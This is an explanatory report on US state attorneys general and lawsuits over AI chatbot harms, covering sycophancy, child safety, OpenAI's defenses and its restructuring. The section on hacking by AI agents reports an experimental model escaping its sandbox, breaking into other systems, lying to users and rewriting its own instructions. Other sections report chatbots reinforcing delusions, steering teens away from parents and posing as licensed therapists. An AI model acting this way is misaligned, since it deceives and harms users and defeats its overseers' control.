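California had already passed a law with related aims, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, when the attorneys general wrote their December letter. It was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that advises companies on dealing with attorneys general, developers of the most powerful models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report on their risk assessments, and the state's attorney general enforces the act. Because the act is aimed at catastrophes, a company could comply and still sell a highly sycophantic chatbot.

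For recalls, the attorneys general pointed to a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of goods such as toys and appliances. A company can easily recall a chatbot model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI showed in April 2025, but recalling one that people have downloaded, such as Meta's Llama models, is practically impossible. The attorneys general also wanted recall procedures with "provable track records of success", which few companies could have had so early in the product's history.

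A permanent warning is easy to add but would probably do the least good. People stop noticing labels that never change, and a chatbot can tell a deluded user that the label does not apply to him. The warning would also let the company's lawyers argue that the user knew the risk.

Companies would probably resist parts of the incident reporting more strongly. The attorneys general wanted them to publish the specific changes they make to training data after detecting a sycophantic or delusional output, and competitors would study them closely. Companies would also have to notify users about "potentially harmful" outputs. Since any falsehood counts as delusional, they would have to decide which of an enormous number of errors could hurt someone.

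The attorneys general were more cautious about reporting what users say in private conversations. They asked each company to publish a protocol on "whether and when" it would report drug use, threats of violence or self-harm to mental health professionals, the police or parents, so a company could comply by saying that it never reports anyone. This flexibility is sensible because people who fear a visit from the police may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts.

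The demand to separate revenue from safety addresses the commercial reason for flattery, which is that users return to a chatbot that makes them feel good. The demand is eight words long and doesn't explain how to separate the two. A related demand is that companies should judge employees and leaders on safety outcomes as well as growth or revenue. In October, California and Delaware had secured a more concrete safeguard from OpenAI, a committee of its nonprofit's board that can halt a model's release.

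### The legal theories

The attorneys general say companies can face civil liability for failing to warn users of risks, marketing defective products, engaging in unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices, and failing to protect children's privacy online. The claims about warnings and defects depend partly on whether a chatbot counts as a product. The judge in the Setzer case had allowed such claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app itself and not the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to flattery, because the alleged defect is in what the chatbot says.

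The attorneys general also call sycophancy a "dark pattern", meaning a design that manipulates people into choices they would not otherwise make. Elsewhere in the letter, they describe it as an unintended result of training. These descriptions are legally compatible because a state can often prove that a practice is unfair without proving intent. But a company will find it harder to call the effect an accident if it keeps selling a chatbot after learning that it flatters people dangerously.

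The August letter had mentioned criminal law without citing a statute. In December the attorneys general cited several, on encouraging a crime, coercing someone into suicide and corrupting a minor. They also cited *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts' highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who had urged her boyfriend by text message to kill himself. The conviction required proof of reckless conduct but not of an intention to kill. Prosecutors might find that standard easier to meet against a company that ignored repeated warnings, although Carter wrote her messages herself, whereas a chatbot generates its answers without an employee writing them.

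Licensing law has proved more practical. The attorneys general wrote that it is illegal to give mental health advice without a license. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State, which is separate from the attorney general's office, sued Character.AI over this. One of the company's characters, "Emilie", allegedly claimed to be a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a fake license number. *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) notes that almost every state has a licensing authority that could bring a similar case. These authorities would not have to show that anyone was hurt.

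Other legal theories in the letter were weaker. The attorneys general cited Vermont's new code on designing online products for children, which was not due to take effect until 2027. They also cited US Supreme Court decisions to argue that chatbots violate parents' rights by telling children to keep secrets. Those decisions limit what governments may do to families, so they offer little basis for suing a company.

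### Who stayed out

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists signatories from 38 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. California and Texas, the two most populous states, did not sign.

California's absence is the more surprising, because 10 of the 12 businesses that received the letter have their addresses there and its attorney general had signed in August. His agreement with OpenAI on its restructuring, reached six weeks before the December letter, can't be the whole explanation, since Delaware's attorney general had also just cleared the restructuring and still signed. Texas had not signed in August either, and it was already running its own investigations.

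Tennessee and North Carolina, which had helped lead the August letter, did not sign either. Of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, five had signed the December letter and three (Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska) had not.

Connecticut Attorney General William Tong called the letter the consensus of "nearly every attorney general". In his office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), he said he expected his colleagues to stay active in 2026 and defend the states' right to fill an "inexcusable federal vacuum".

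### How the companies answered

OpenAI gave the fullest early response. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reports that a spokesperson said the company was reviewing the letter and shared the attorneys general's concerns. The company was continuing to train ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help. OpenAI did not accept any of the sixteen demands in that response.

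Perplexity said that it led the industry in making AI more accurate and that this work was "neither simple nor political". ConsumerAffairs reported that Microsoft, Google and Meta declined to comment and that the other companies did not immediately respond.

The deadline passed, and on 27 July 2026 Taylor and colleagues, lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, wrote that the major AI companies had still not released a public statement on the letter. Some companies may have answered privately. The attorneys general had asked for replies by email and for meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and company lawyers would have good reason to keep written promises confidential.

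xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did meet several attorneys general in January 2026, but over a different problem. Users of X, the social media platform it owns, had been prompting Grok to "undress" photographs of women and children. After the meeting, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a letter of its own. They acknowledged that its new limits appeared to have reduced the number of such images but wanted proof that the limits would last, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI* (2026). Those images were public and plainly abusive, whereas flattery takes place in private and many users like it. This probably helps explain why xAI moved faster on the images than the industry did on sycophancy.

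### Sycophancy in 2026

In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI and subpoenaed documents on sycophancy, among other subjects (Moon, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*, 2026). Unlike the subpoena, which is binding, the December letter had asked companies to publish test results and complaint statistics voluntarily. OpenAI said that it took the concerns seriously and intended to "engage constructively" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

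The eight states that sued in October allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it abuses this trust by reinforcing their delusions, Platformer reports. This goes further than the December letter, in which the attorneys general treated flattery mainly as a side effect of training. In response to the suit, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers, including a version of ChatGPT for teens introduced in August. Most of these measures do little to protect adults from a chatbot that agrees with their delusions.

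Neither the subpoena nor the lawsuits measure how sycophantic current models are. The deaths in the letter date from 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have released several generations of models since then. Newer models may flatter users less, but neither the old cases nor OpenAI's list of safety features can show whether they do. Running the same tests on old and new models, including conversations that last for weeks, would provide better evidence.

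## Investigations and lawsuits over chatbot harms

Texas signed neither of the 2025 letters, but it had been taking formal action over AI products since 2024. Utah, Kentucky and Florida later sued over chatbots, and eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. By early December 2026, the only reported ruling in the states' cases against OpenAI decided which court would hear Florida's case. No judge or jury had yet decided whether ChatGPT harmed anyone or whether OpenAI deceived its users.

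### Texas: one settlement and two investigations

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. At least four large Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning that the software almost never made up dangerous information about a patient. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Republican, investigated the company under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals.

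Such a low rate is hard to prove. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can only say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, and someone qualified would have to compare each one with the patient's chart. The result also depends on which errors the company counts as severe.

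Pieces settled in September 2024. It paid no penalty, admitted no wrongdoing and maintained that its figure was accurate. For five years, it must either explain to customers how it calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor check the figure. During that time, it must also warn customers of harmful uses it knows about. If Pieces breaks the agreement, Texas can use the breach as evidence that the company violated the act. The settlement covers only what Pieces tells hospitals about its software and doesn't regulate the software itself.

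In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued Character.AI, Paxton began investigating it and 14 other companies, including Instagram, Reddit and Discord. This time he relied on two newer state laws. The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment (SCOPE) Act forbids online services from sharing or selling a child's personal information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to manage the child's account. The Texas Data Privacy and Security Act requires companies to give notice and get consent to use children's data.

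These laws fit some chatbots better than others. The SCOPE Act covers services that let users interact socially, keep a profile and post content that others can see. Character.AI's users publish the characters they invent, so the company plausibly qualifies, but a plain question-and-answer assistant might not. Before the investigation began, a federal judge had blocked the act's requirement to filter harmful content for minors, citing free speech. Texas could therefore ask Character.AI about data and parental tools with more confidence than about what its characters said to children.

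Paxton opened another investigation into Character.AI on 18 August 2025, a week before the joint letter on chatbots and children. He also investigated Meta AI Studio, which lets Meta's users build their own chatbots. Both services hosted characters that posed as therapists, and one of the most popular on Character.AI was called "Psychologist". Paxton issued investigative demands to find out whether the companies had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health help, and whether they had promised confidentiality while recording conversations and using them for advertising or product development.

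Both companies pointed to their disclaimers. Meta said it labels its chatbots as AI and tells people that they are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said it adds a further warning when a character's name includes a word like "therapist" or "doctor". Disclaimers are a partial defense at best, because courts in deception cases usually consider the overall impression, and small print may not outweigh a character that spends an hour behaving like a therapist. But neither company had written most of these characters, so Texas would have to show that the companies promoted them or knowingly let them mislead people.

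By the end of 2025, Texas had announced no lawsuit or settlement in either of its chatbot investigations. Unlike Pieces, a small company with one measurable claim, Character.AI and Meta host millions of characters and make few claims that an investigator can measure.

### The first lawsuits: Snap and Character.AI

Utah sued Snap, the owner of the messaging app Snapchat, on 30 June 2025 under the state's consumer protection and privacy laws. Most of the case concerns ordinary social media complaints, such as addictive features and the sale of drugs through the app. The rest concerns My AI, a chatbot that Snap built on OpenAI's technology and placed at the top of users' chat lists in 2023. Utah alleges that My AI advised an account registered to a 15-year-old on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana, and one registered to a 13-year-old on preparing for sex with a 31-year-old. Testers ran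 those accounts, so the conversations are evidence of what the chatbot could produce, as with the tests of Character.AI in the December letter.

The FTC had already examined My AI. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it referred a complaint about the chatbot to the Department of Justice. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became the agency's chairman days later, objected to the referral. The department had not brought a case when Utah, a Republican state, sued.

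Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, also a Republican, sued Character.AI in state court on 8 January 2026. His office called it the first state lawsuit against a chatbot company. Kentucky alleges that the company violated the state's Consumer Protection Act by marketing its characters as harmless entertainment while they exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended chat six weeks earlier. The ban gives a judge less reason to issue an order forbidding what the company has already stopped doing, but Kentucky can still seek penalties for the years before the ban.

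The day before Kentucky sued, court filings disclosed that Character.AI and Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology, had agreed to settle with several families, including Sewell Setzer's. The families' cases had come closer than any others to a trial on whether a chatbot contributed to a child's death, and the settlement left the states without a verdict to build on.

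### Florida's case against OpenAI

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in rural Highlands County on 1 June 2026. His office had also opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). A coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed the company the same month as the lawsuit. The first paragraph of the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) reads only "Not so", with a footnote to OpenAI's web page on ChatGPT's parental controls.

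Florida named five OpenAI entities as defendants, including the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. According to the Miami Herald, Uthmeier told reporters he had named Altman personally because Altman had been "very central" to pushing some of the most harmful features. He said damages could reach billions of dollars.

According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing warnings from its own staff. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), recounts the state's allegations that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan several killings and gave instructions to children who were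 considering suicide. Florida also alleges that users have lost critical thinking skills and that minors have become addicted to a tool that feigns compassion to collect their data. Those two allegations would need a different kind of proof, since no single conversation can show that ChatGPT has weakened people's thinking in general.

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025, and Florida alleges that he had received information from ChatGPT. Uthmeier also cited violence in other states.

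Florida's complaint is more than 80 pages long, contains ten counts, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The counts fall under five kinds of law, and the state must prove different things for each.

| Claim | What Florida generally has to show | Where OpenAI is likely to resist |
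|---|---|---|
| Unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI's statements or omissions would probably mislead a reasonable consumer | Whether phrases such as "safe" are specific enough to be false |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI knew a statement was false, and people relied on it and suffered for it | What executives knew, and who relied on them |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed people a duty of care, and its carelessness injured them | Whether it owes a duty to the victims of a user's crime |
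| Strict liability | A defective product injured someone, whether or not the maker was careless | Whether ChatGPT is a product at all |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | Whether nuisance law covers the design of a lawful service |

The first claim is the safest for Florida because it doesn't require proving what caused any one death. Negligence and strict liability are harder because they require proof of causation and because the right to damages for an injury normally belongs to the injured person. Florida would have to identify a loss of its own or persuade the judge that it can sue on its residents' behalf.

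OpenAI's written reply, reproduced in Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), concentrated on children. The company listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and a tool that predicts a user's age. If the tool is unsure, the user gets the protective version by default. This reduces one weakness of the 2025 parental controls, which worked only if a teenager accepted them. It does not answer the allegations about adults, including the Florida State University gunman, who was 20.

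### Which court, and whether to act before trial

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to Judge Aileen Cannon's federal court in Fort Pierce, arguing that the suit raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Companies often prefer federal court to the courts of the state that is suing them. An out-of-state company can usually move a case there by showing that the two sides are citizens of different states, but OpenAI couldn't use that argument because a state isn't a citizen of any state.

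The argument rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Florida alleges that ChatGPT collected such information without checking ages. The state cited violations of the act as part of a claim under its own consumer protection law, rather than suing under the act itself.

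In September 2026 the federal court returned the case to state court in Highlands County. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law, and held that "complete preemption" did not apply. That rare doctrine applies when Congress has taken over a subject so thoroughly that a claim under state law counts as a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that federal law overrides part of the case, because ordinary preemption is a defense that state judges can rule on.

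The dispute had taken up much of the summer. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before any trial. According to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026), he wants the court to stop OpenAI from doing the following:

- developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- letting minors in Florida use ChatGPT
- collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
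- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- having the chatbot speak like a person, including in the first person, or prolong conversations to keep users engaged

To grant such an order, a judge normally has to find that the state will probably win and that the harm must be addressed before trial. The requests about children's data and false statements are the most modest, because they largely require OpenAI to obey existing law. Keeping minors in one state off ChatGPT would go further, but it is practical because OpenAI already estimates its users' ages.

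The request about new models goes much further. OpenAI does not develop a separate model for Florida, so a county judge would in effect be setting conditions on research in California that affects users everywhere. The US Constitution limits a state's power to regulate business outside its borders, and OpenAI would almost certainly appeal. Uthmeier must also connect the order to the wrong he alleges. If the wrong is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, the court could order the company to stop making that claim without restricting new models.

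Uthmeier tried to close this gap by citing OpenAI's own statements. His office told the court that OpenAI had publicly endorsed restraints of this kind: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Uthmeier said in a video that Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down. The argument is effective politically but weaker legally, because a company can favor a rule for the whole industry and still object to a court order that binds it alone. No decision on the motion had been reported by early December.

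### The eight suits of October 2026

The eight states that sued on 14 October filed separately, each in its own courts. Seven of the attorneys general are Republicans, and the eighth, Kris Mayes of Arizona, is a Democrat. Her office announced her suit in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Matthew Bergman called the suits the most significant coordinated state action yet against an AI company. He has an interest in saying so because his Social Media Victims Law Center represents families in similar cases, but no larger group of states had sued an AI company.

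Because the suits are separate, OpenAI has to persuade eight judges, any of whom could rule for the states. The rulings could also conflict. If one judge ordered ChatGPT to stop talking like a friend and another found such an order unconstitutional, OpenAI would have to run different versions in different states or follow the stricter rule everywhere.

Eight states have sued OpenAI, and all eight accuse it of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence and reinforce delusions. Katz reports in *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (2026) that the states also accuse the company of misleading users about the risks of a chatbot that mimics human relationships. In Arkansas's suit, Attorney General Tim Griffin alleges that OpenAI hid ChatGPT's safety risks from the people of the state.

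Fostering emotional dependence is a different allegation from giving bad advice, because a chatbot could give accurate medical information every time and still lead a lonely teenager to prefer it to people. Arizona, for example, alleges in its complaint that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and at times discourages them from sharing the same information with parents, friends or the authorities. If conversation logs confirm this, the state would have evidence of a pattern that parents cannot easily detect, because the chatbot would be steering children away from the people who might notice.

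The states allege that OpenAI misled parents about how safe the chatbot was for children, and that it led the public to believe ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety in pursuit of profit. A statement about testing is easier to check than one about safety, because investigators can compare it with test schedules, staffing and staff messages. The coalition that subpoenaed OpenAI in June may obtain such documents.

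Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on the testing of advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). As in the Meta cases, the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If an Arkansas jury found 75,000 violations, as New Mexico's jury did against Meta, the maximum would be $750 million. The states allege that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, so a count based on users could be much higher in a larger state.

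Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds safeguards. A judge would first have to define "self-improving models." A broad definition would cover the way engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code for the next model. A definition limited to systems that retrain themselves without human direction might not cover anything OpenAI admits to building. The judge would also need a test for the safeguards, and consumer protection law doesn't contain one.

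In Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the Associated Press notes that all of the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This would not protect OpenAI from penalties for what it did earlier, but it matters more for a court order, which concerns future conduct. The states answer that the current version may be no safer. A week before the suits, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media and technology for families, said that some of the protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

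### Hacking by AI agents

The eight suits allege both harm to users and loss of control over AI models. The states accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that broke into other companies' systems, lied to human users and wrote themselves new mission instructions. One state calls these models "cyberhacking agents". An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for example by running programs or using websites. Idaho made the most extreme allegation, that OpenAI's conduct had brought "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

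These allegations grew out of an incident in July 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird announced a letter from 15 states demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The states wrote that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its testing environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The model got out by exploiting a software vulnerability and then reached the internet.

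The coalition mainly demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly. Unlike the two letters of 2025, this letter dealt with loss of control, and at least one state soon followed it with a binding demand. On 21 August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI for all potentially relevant documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws as the legal basis. Alabama had not signed the August 2025 letter on children.

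Florida added more incidents to its motion in September: the Hugging Face breach, an attack on the code-sharing service RubyGems, attempts to hack US government websites, and an agent's access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That total is hard to interpret without a breakdown, because an "incident" could be anything from a serious intrusion to an agent ignoring a minor restriction.

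The states present the hacking of Hugging Face as evidence about OpenAI's promises. The break-in alone is not obviously a consumer protection matter, because Hugging Face was not a customer misled by OpenAI's advertising. But if OpenAI told the public that it tested its systems carefully, and then lost control of a model during a test, that promise may have been false. Parents might reasonably care about this when choosing a chatbot for their children, even if their children never use the model that escaped.

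OpenAI can reply that its promises were about ChatGPT, while the July incident involved an experimental model being tested. That reply would be stronger if research and products had separate teams, managers, procedures and safeguards, and documents can show whether they did. A court could also decide that some of the company's safety statements covered all its work.

Under this theory, companies that publish detailed accounts of their safety testing give attorneys general more statements to check against events than companies that say nothing. A state that wins this way might lead companies to disclose less, unless another law requires disclosure. Public nuisance law avoids this problem because it does not depend on a promise. Florida had included a nuisance claim in June, and California's attorney general also called OpenAI a public nuisance in his own suit in November, as Scripps News'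 *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it was reviewing "misaligned models", meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, and had found nothing close to the July incident. This is the company's own account of its systems, and in it OpenAI did not dispute the July incident.

### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has publicly defended ChatGPT mainly by describing how teenagers use it. The company says that the service is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Levy reports that the company also says teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it. But a low average doesn't rule out heavy use by a few, and the alleged victims are mostly people who talked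 to chatbots at great length. If 98 teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and two spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made a similar appeal after its settlement in August. A lawsuit against one company does let its rivals compete with fewer restrictions, but that objection concerns the remedy and doesn't address the allegations.

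OpenAI's legal defenses are clearest in private lawsuits, where it has already had to answer the claims against it. Those defenses concern causation, free speech and Section 230, the federal law that limits online platforms' liability.

In the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI told a California court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. It said that he had been at risk before he used the chatbot, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The terms-of-use argument is the least persuasive morally, and perhaps legally, because a company that knows teenagers get around a safeguard can foresee that they will do it again. The repeated referrals are better evidence for OpenAI, but recommending a crisis line may do little good if the chatbot then continues a harmful conversation,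 so the order of the messages matters more than the number of referrals.

OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also asked a federal court to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. It added that ChatGPT cannot be a defective product because it isn't a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

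The defense about factual information is strong where ChatGPT gave information available in any library. It is weaker if the whole conversation revealed a plan, because the company's systems could read all of it, unlike a librarian answering one question. Florida's negligence claim raises the same dispute. The states' deception claims against OpenAI largely avoid it, because a state can win by proving that the company misled consumers, regardless of what a particular user did next.

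OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment. A widow whose husband died in the shooting has told the court that the amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In May 2025, the judge in the Setzer case considered a similar defense from Character.AI. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The case settled before a higher court could review either point.

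This defense is stronger against some of the states' requests than others. The First Amendment does not protect false commercial advertising, so a court can punish OpenAI if it lied about its tests. The defense is stronger against Florida's request to forbid ChatGPT to use the word "I", because such an order would regulate what the chatbot writes to millions of adults who may like it to write that way. Florida could instead ask for a clear and repeated notice that the user is talking to a machine. Courts have accepted many such disclosure rules, although companies can challenge them too.

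Section 230 covers only "information provided by another information content provider", and it defines such a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. OpenAI has claimed this protection in the Raine case. It could argue that ChatGPT only recombines text that other people wrote and responds to what the user typed.

But the sentences are new, and OpenAI trained the model that composed them, so the company appears to be responsible at least in part. The law's two principal drafters, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said it should not cover generative AI. Their view does not bind courts, but it matches the law's wording. The law may still protect OpenAI when ChatGPT quotes a web page, and courts will have to decide what counts as quotation.

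Section 230 would also give OpenAI little protection against the advertising claims, since OpenAI wrote its own assurances to parents. The states' use of consumer protection law therefore weakens all three defenses. But winning on those claims alone might bring the states penalties and more honest marketing without changing how ChatGPT behaves.

The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI. It previously sued tobacco and opioid companies to recover the cost of treating people harmed by their products, much as US states did. In a Canadian court, OpenAI could not rely on the First Amendment or Section 230, so its defense would depend more on disputing causation.

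## How California and Delaware gained a say in OpenAI's restructuring

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of its business. In October it accepted conditions from Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who in return did not oppose a revised plan. They relied on their power to supervise charities, which applied because OpenAI was a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to make powerful AI benefit humanity.

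### The legal power of each state

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a nonprofit in Delaware in December 2015 and based it in San Francisco. The certificate of incorporation "irrevocably dedicated" OpenAI's property to charitable purposes. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

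A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, and members of the public usually cannot sue either. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries instead. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), so the state's attorney general could act on everyone's behalf.

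Bonta's authority was less obvious. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state where a corporation is incorporated normally governs matters such as its bylaws and board meetings. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of charities and labor leaders argued that California had authority because OpenAI had built up its assets there and the state's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold property in California. Delaware could therefore govern the board's procedures while California protected the assets. California law also lets the attorney general summon a charity's officers to testify under oath and produce records.

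OpenAI never conceded Bonta's authority. Its lawyers told him in the company's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that questions about his authority were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with him. That left the company free to raise them if he sued.

No federal agency had an equivalent power. The Internal Revenue Service can revoke a charity's tax exemption, but this changes the charity's taxes, not who controls it. Federal antitrust officials had looked into Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but their concern was competition. The White House was promoting the company. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data center venture, alongside President Trump. Jennings had opened her review three months earlier, under President Biden, so it did not begin as a reaction to Trump's AI policy.

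### What the first plan would have ended

OpenAI's founders expected to pay for their research with donations. Donors gave $130.5 million, about a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk. By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors agreed that the nonprofit's mission came before their returns.

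OpenAI also capped those returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive no more than $1 billion. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, but its founders thought AGI might make it that profitable.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The new corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and fund work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Bonta and Jennings from legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, compares the plan with the structure it would have replaced.

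| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The directors of the new corporation |
| Place of shareholders' profits | Below the mission | Weighed against a public benefit |
| Profits above the caps | Go to the nonprofit | Reportedly go to shareholders |
| AGI, if OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit governs it | The nonprofit has no special right to it |
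| Who can enforce the duty to the public | The attorneys general | No one on the public's behalf |

The last row concerned Bonta and Jennings most directly, because the plan would have removed the business from their supervision. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to weigh its public purpose properly, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2025 valuation of $300 billion, a 2% stake would have been worth about $6 billion.

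The difference would have mattered if, for example, OpenAI's managers wanted to release a model that some of their researchers thought might escape human control. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit's board could block the release even if the delay cost investors billions, and the attorneys general could sue directors who put investors first. Under the December plan, the corporation's directors could lawfully weigh the danger against the lost revenue, and neither state would have grounds to intervene under charity law.

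The old protections were weaker in practice than in law. The nonprofit's board had full legal control, but when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, it had to take him back within days after most employees threatened to leave. The charities wrote in their petition that people with a financial interest had overturned the board's decision. OpenAI's lawyers called that an "outrageous claim" and said that the board had since added independent directors and stronger rules on conflicts of interest.

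### The review and the petitions

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after press reports of the plan but before OpenAI had announced it. She asked to examine any transaction before it closed, so that charitable assets would not pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake, but he did not promise that it would keep control.

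California followed on 6 December. One of Bonta's deputies asked OpenAI to explain by 8 January how it would move assets out of the nonprofit and what they were worth, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The deputy described the inquiry as already under way. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said it had lasted a year and a half by October 2025. It would therefore have begun in spring 2024, months before news of the plan broke.

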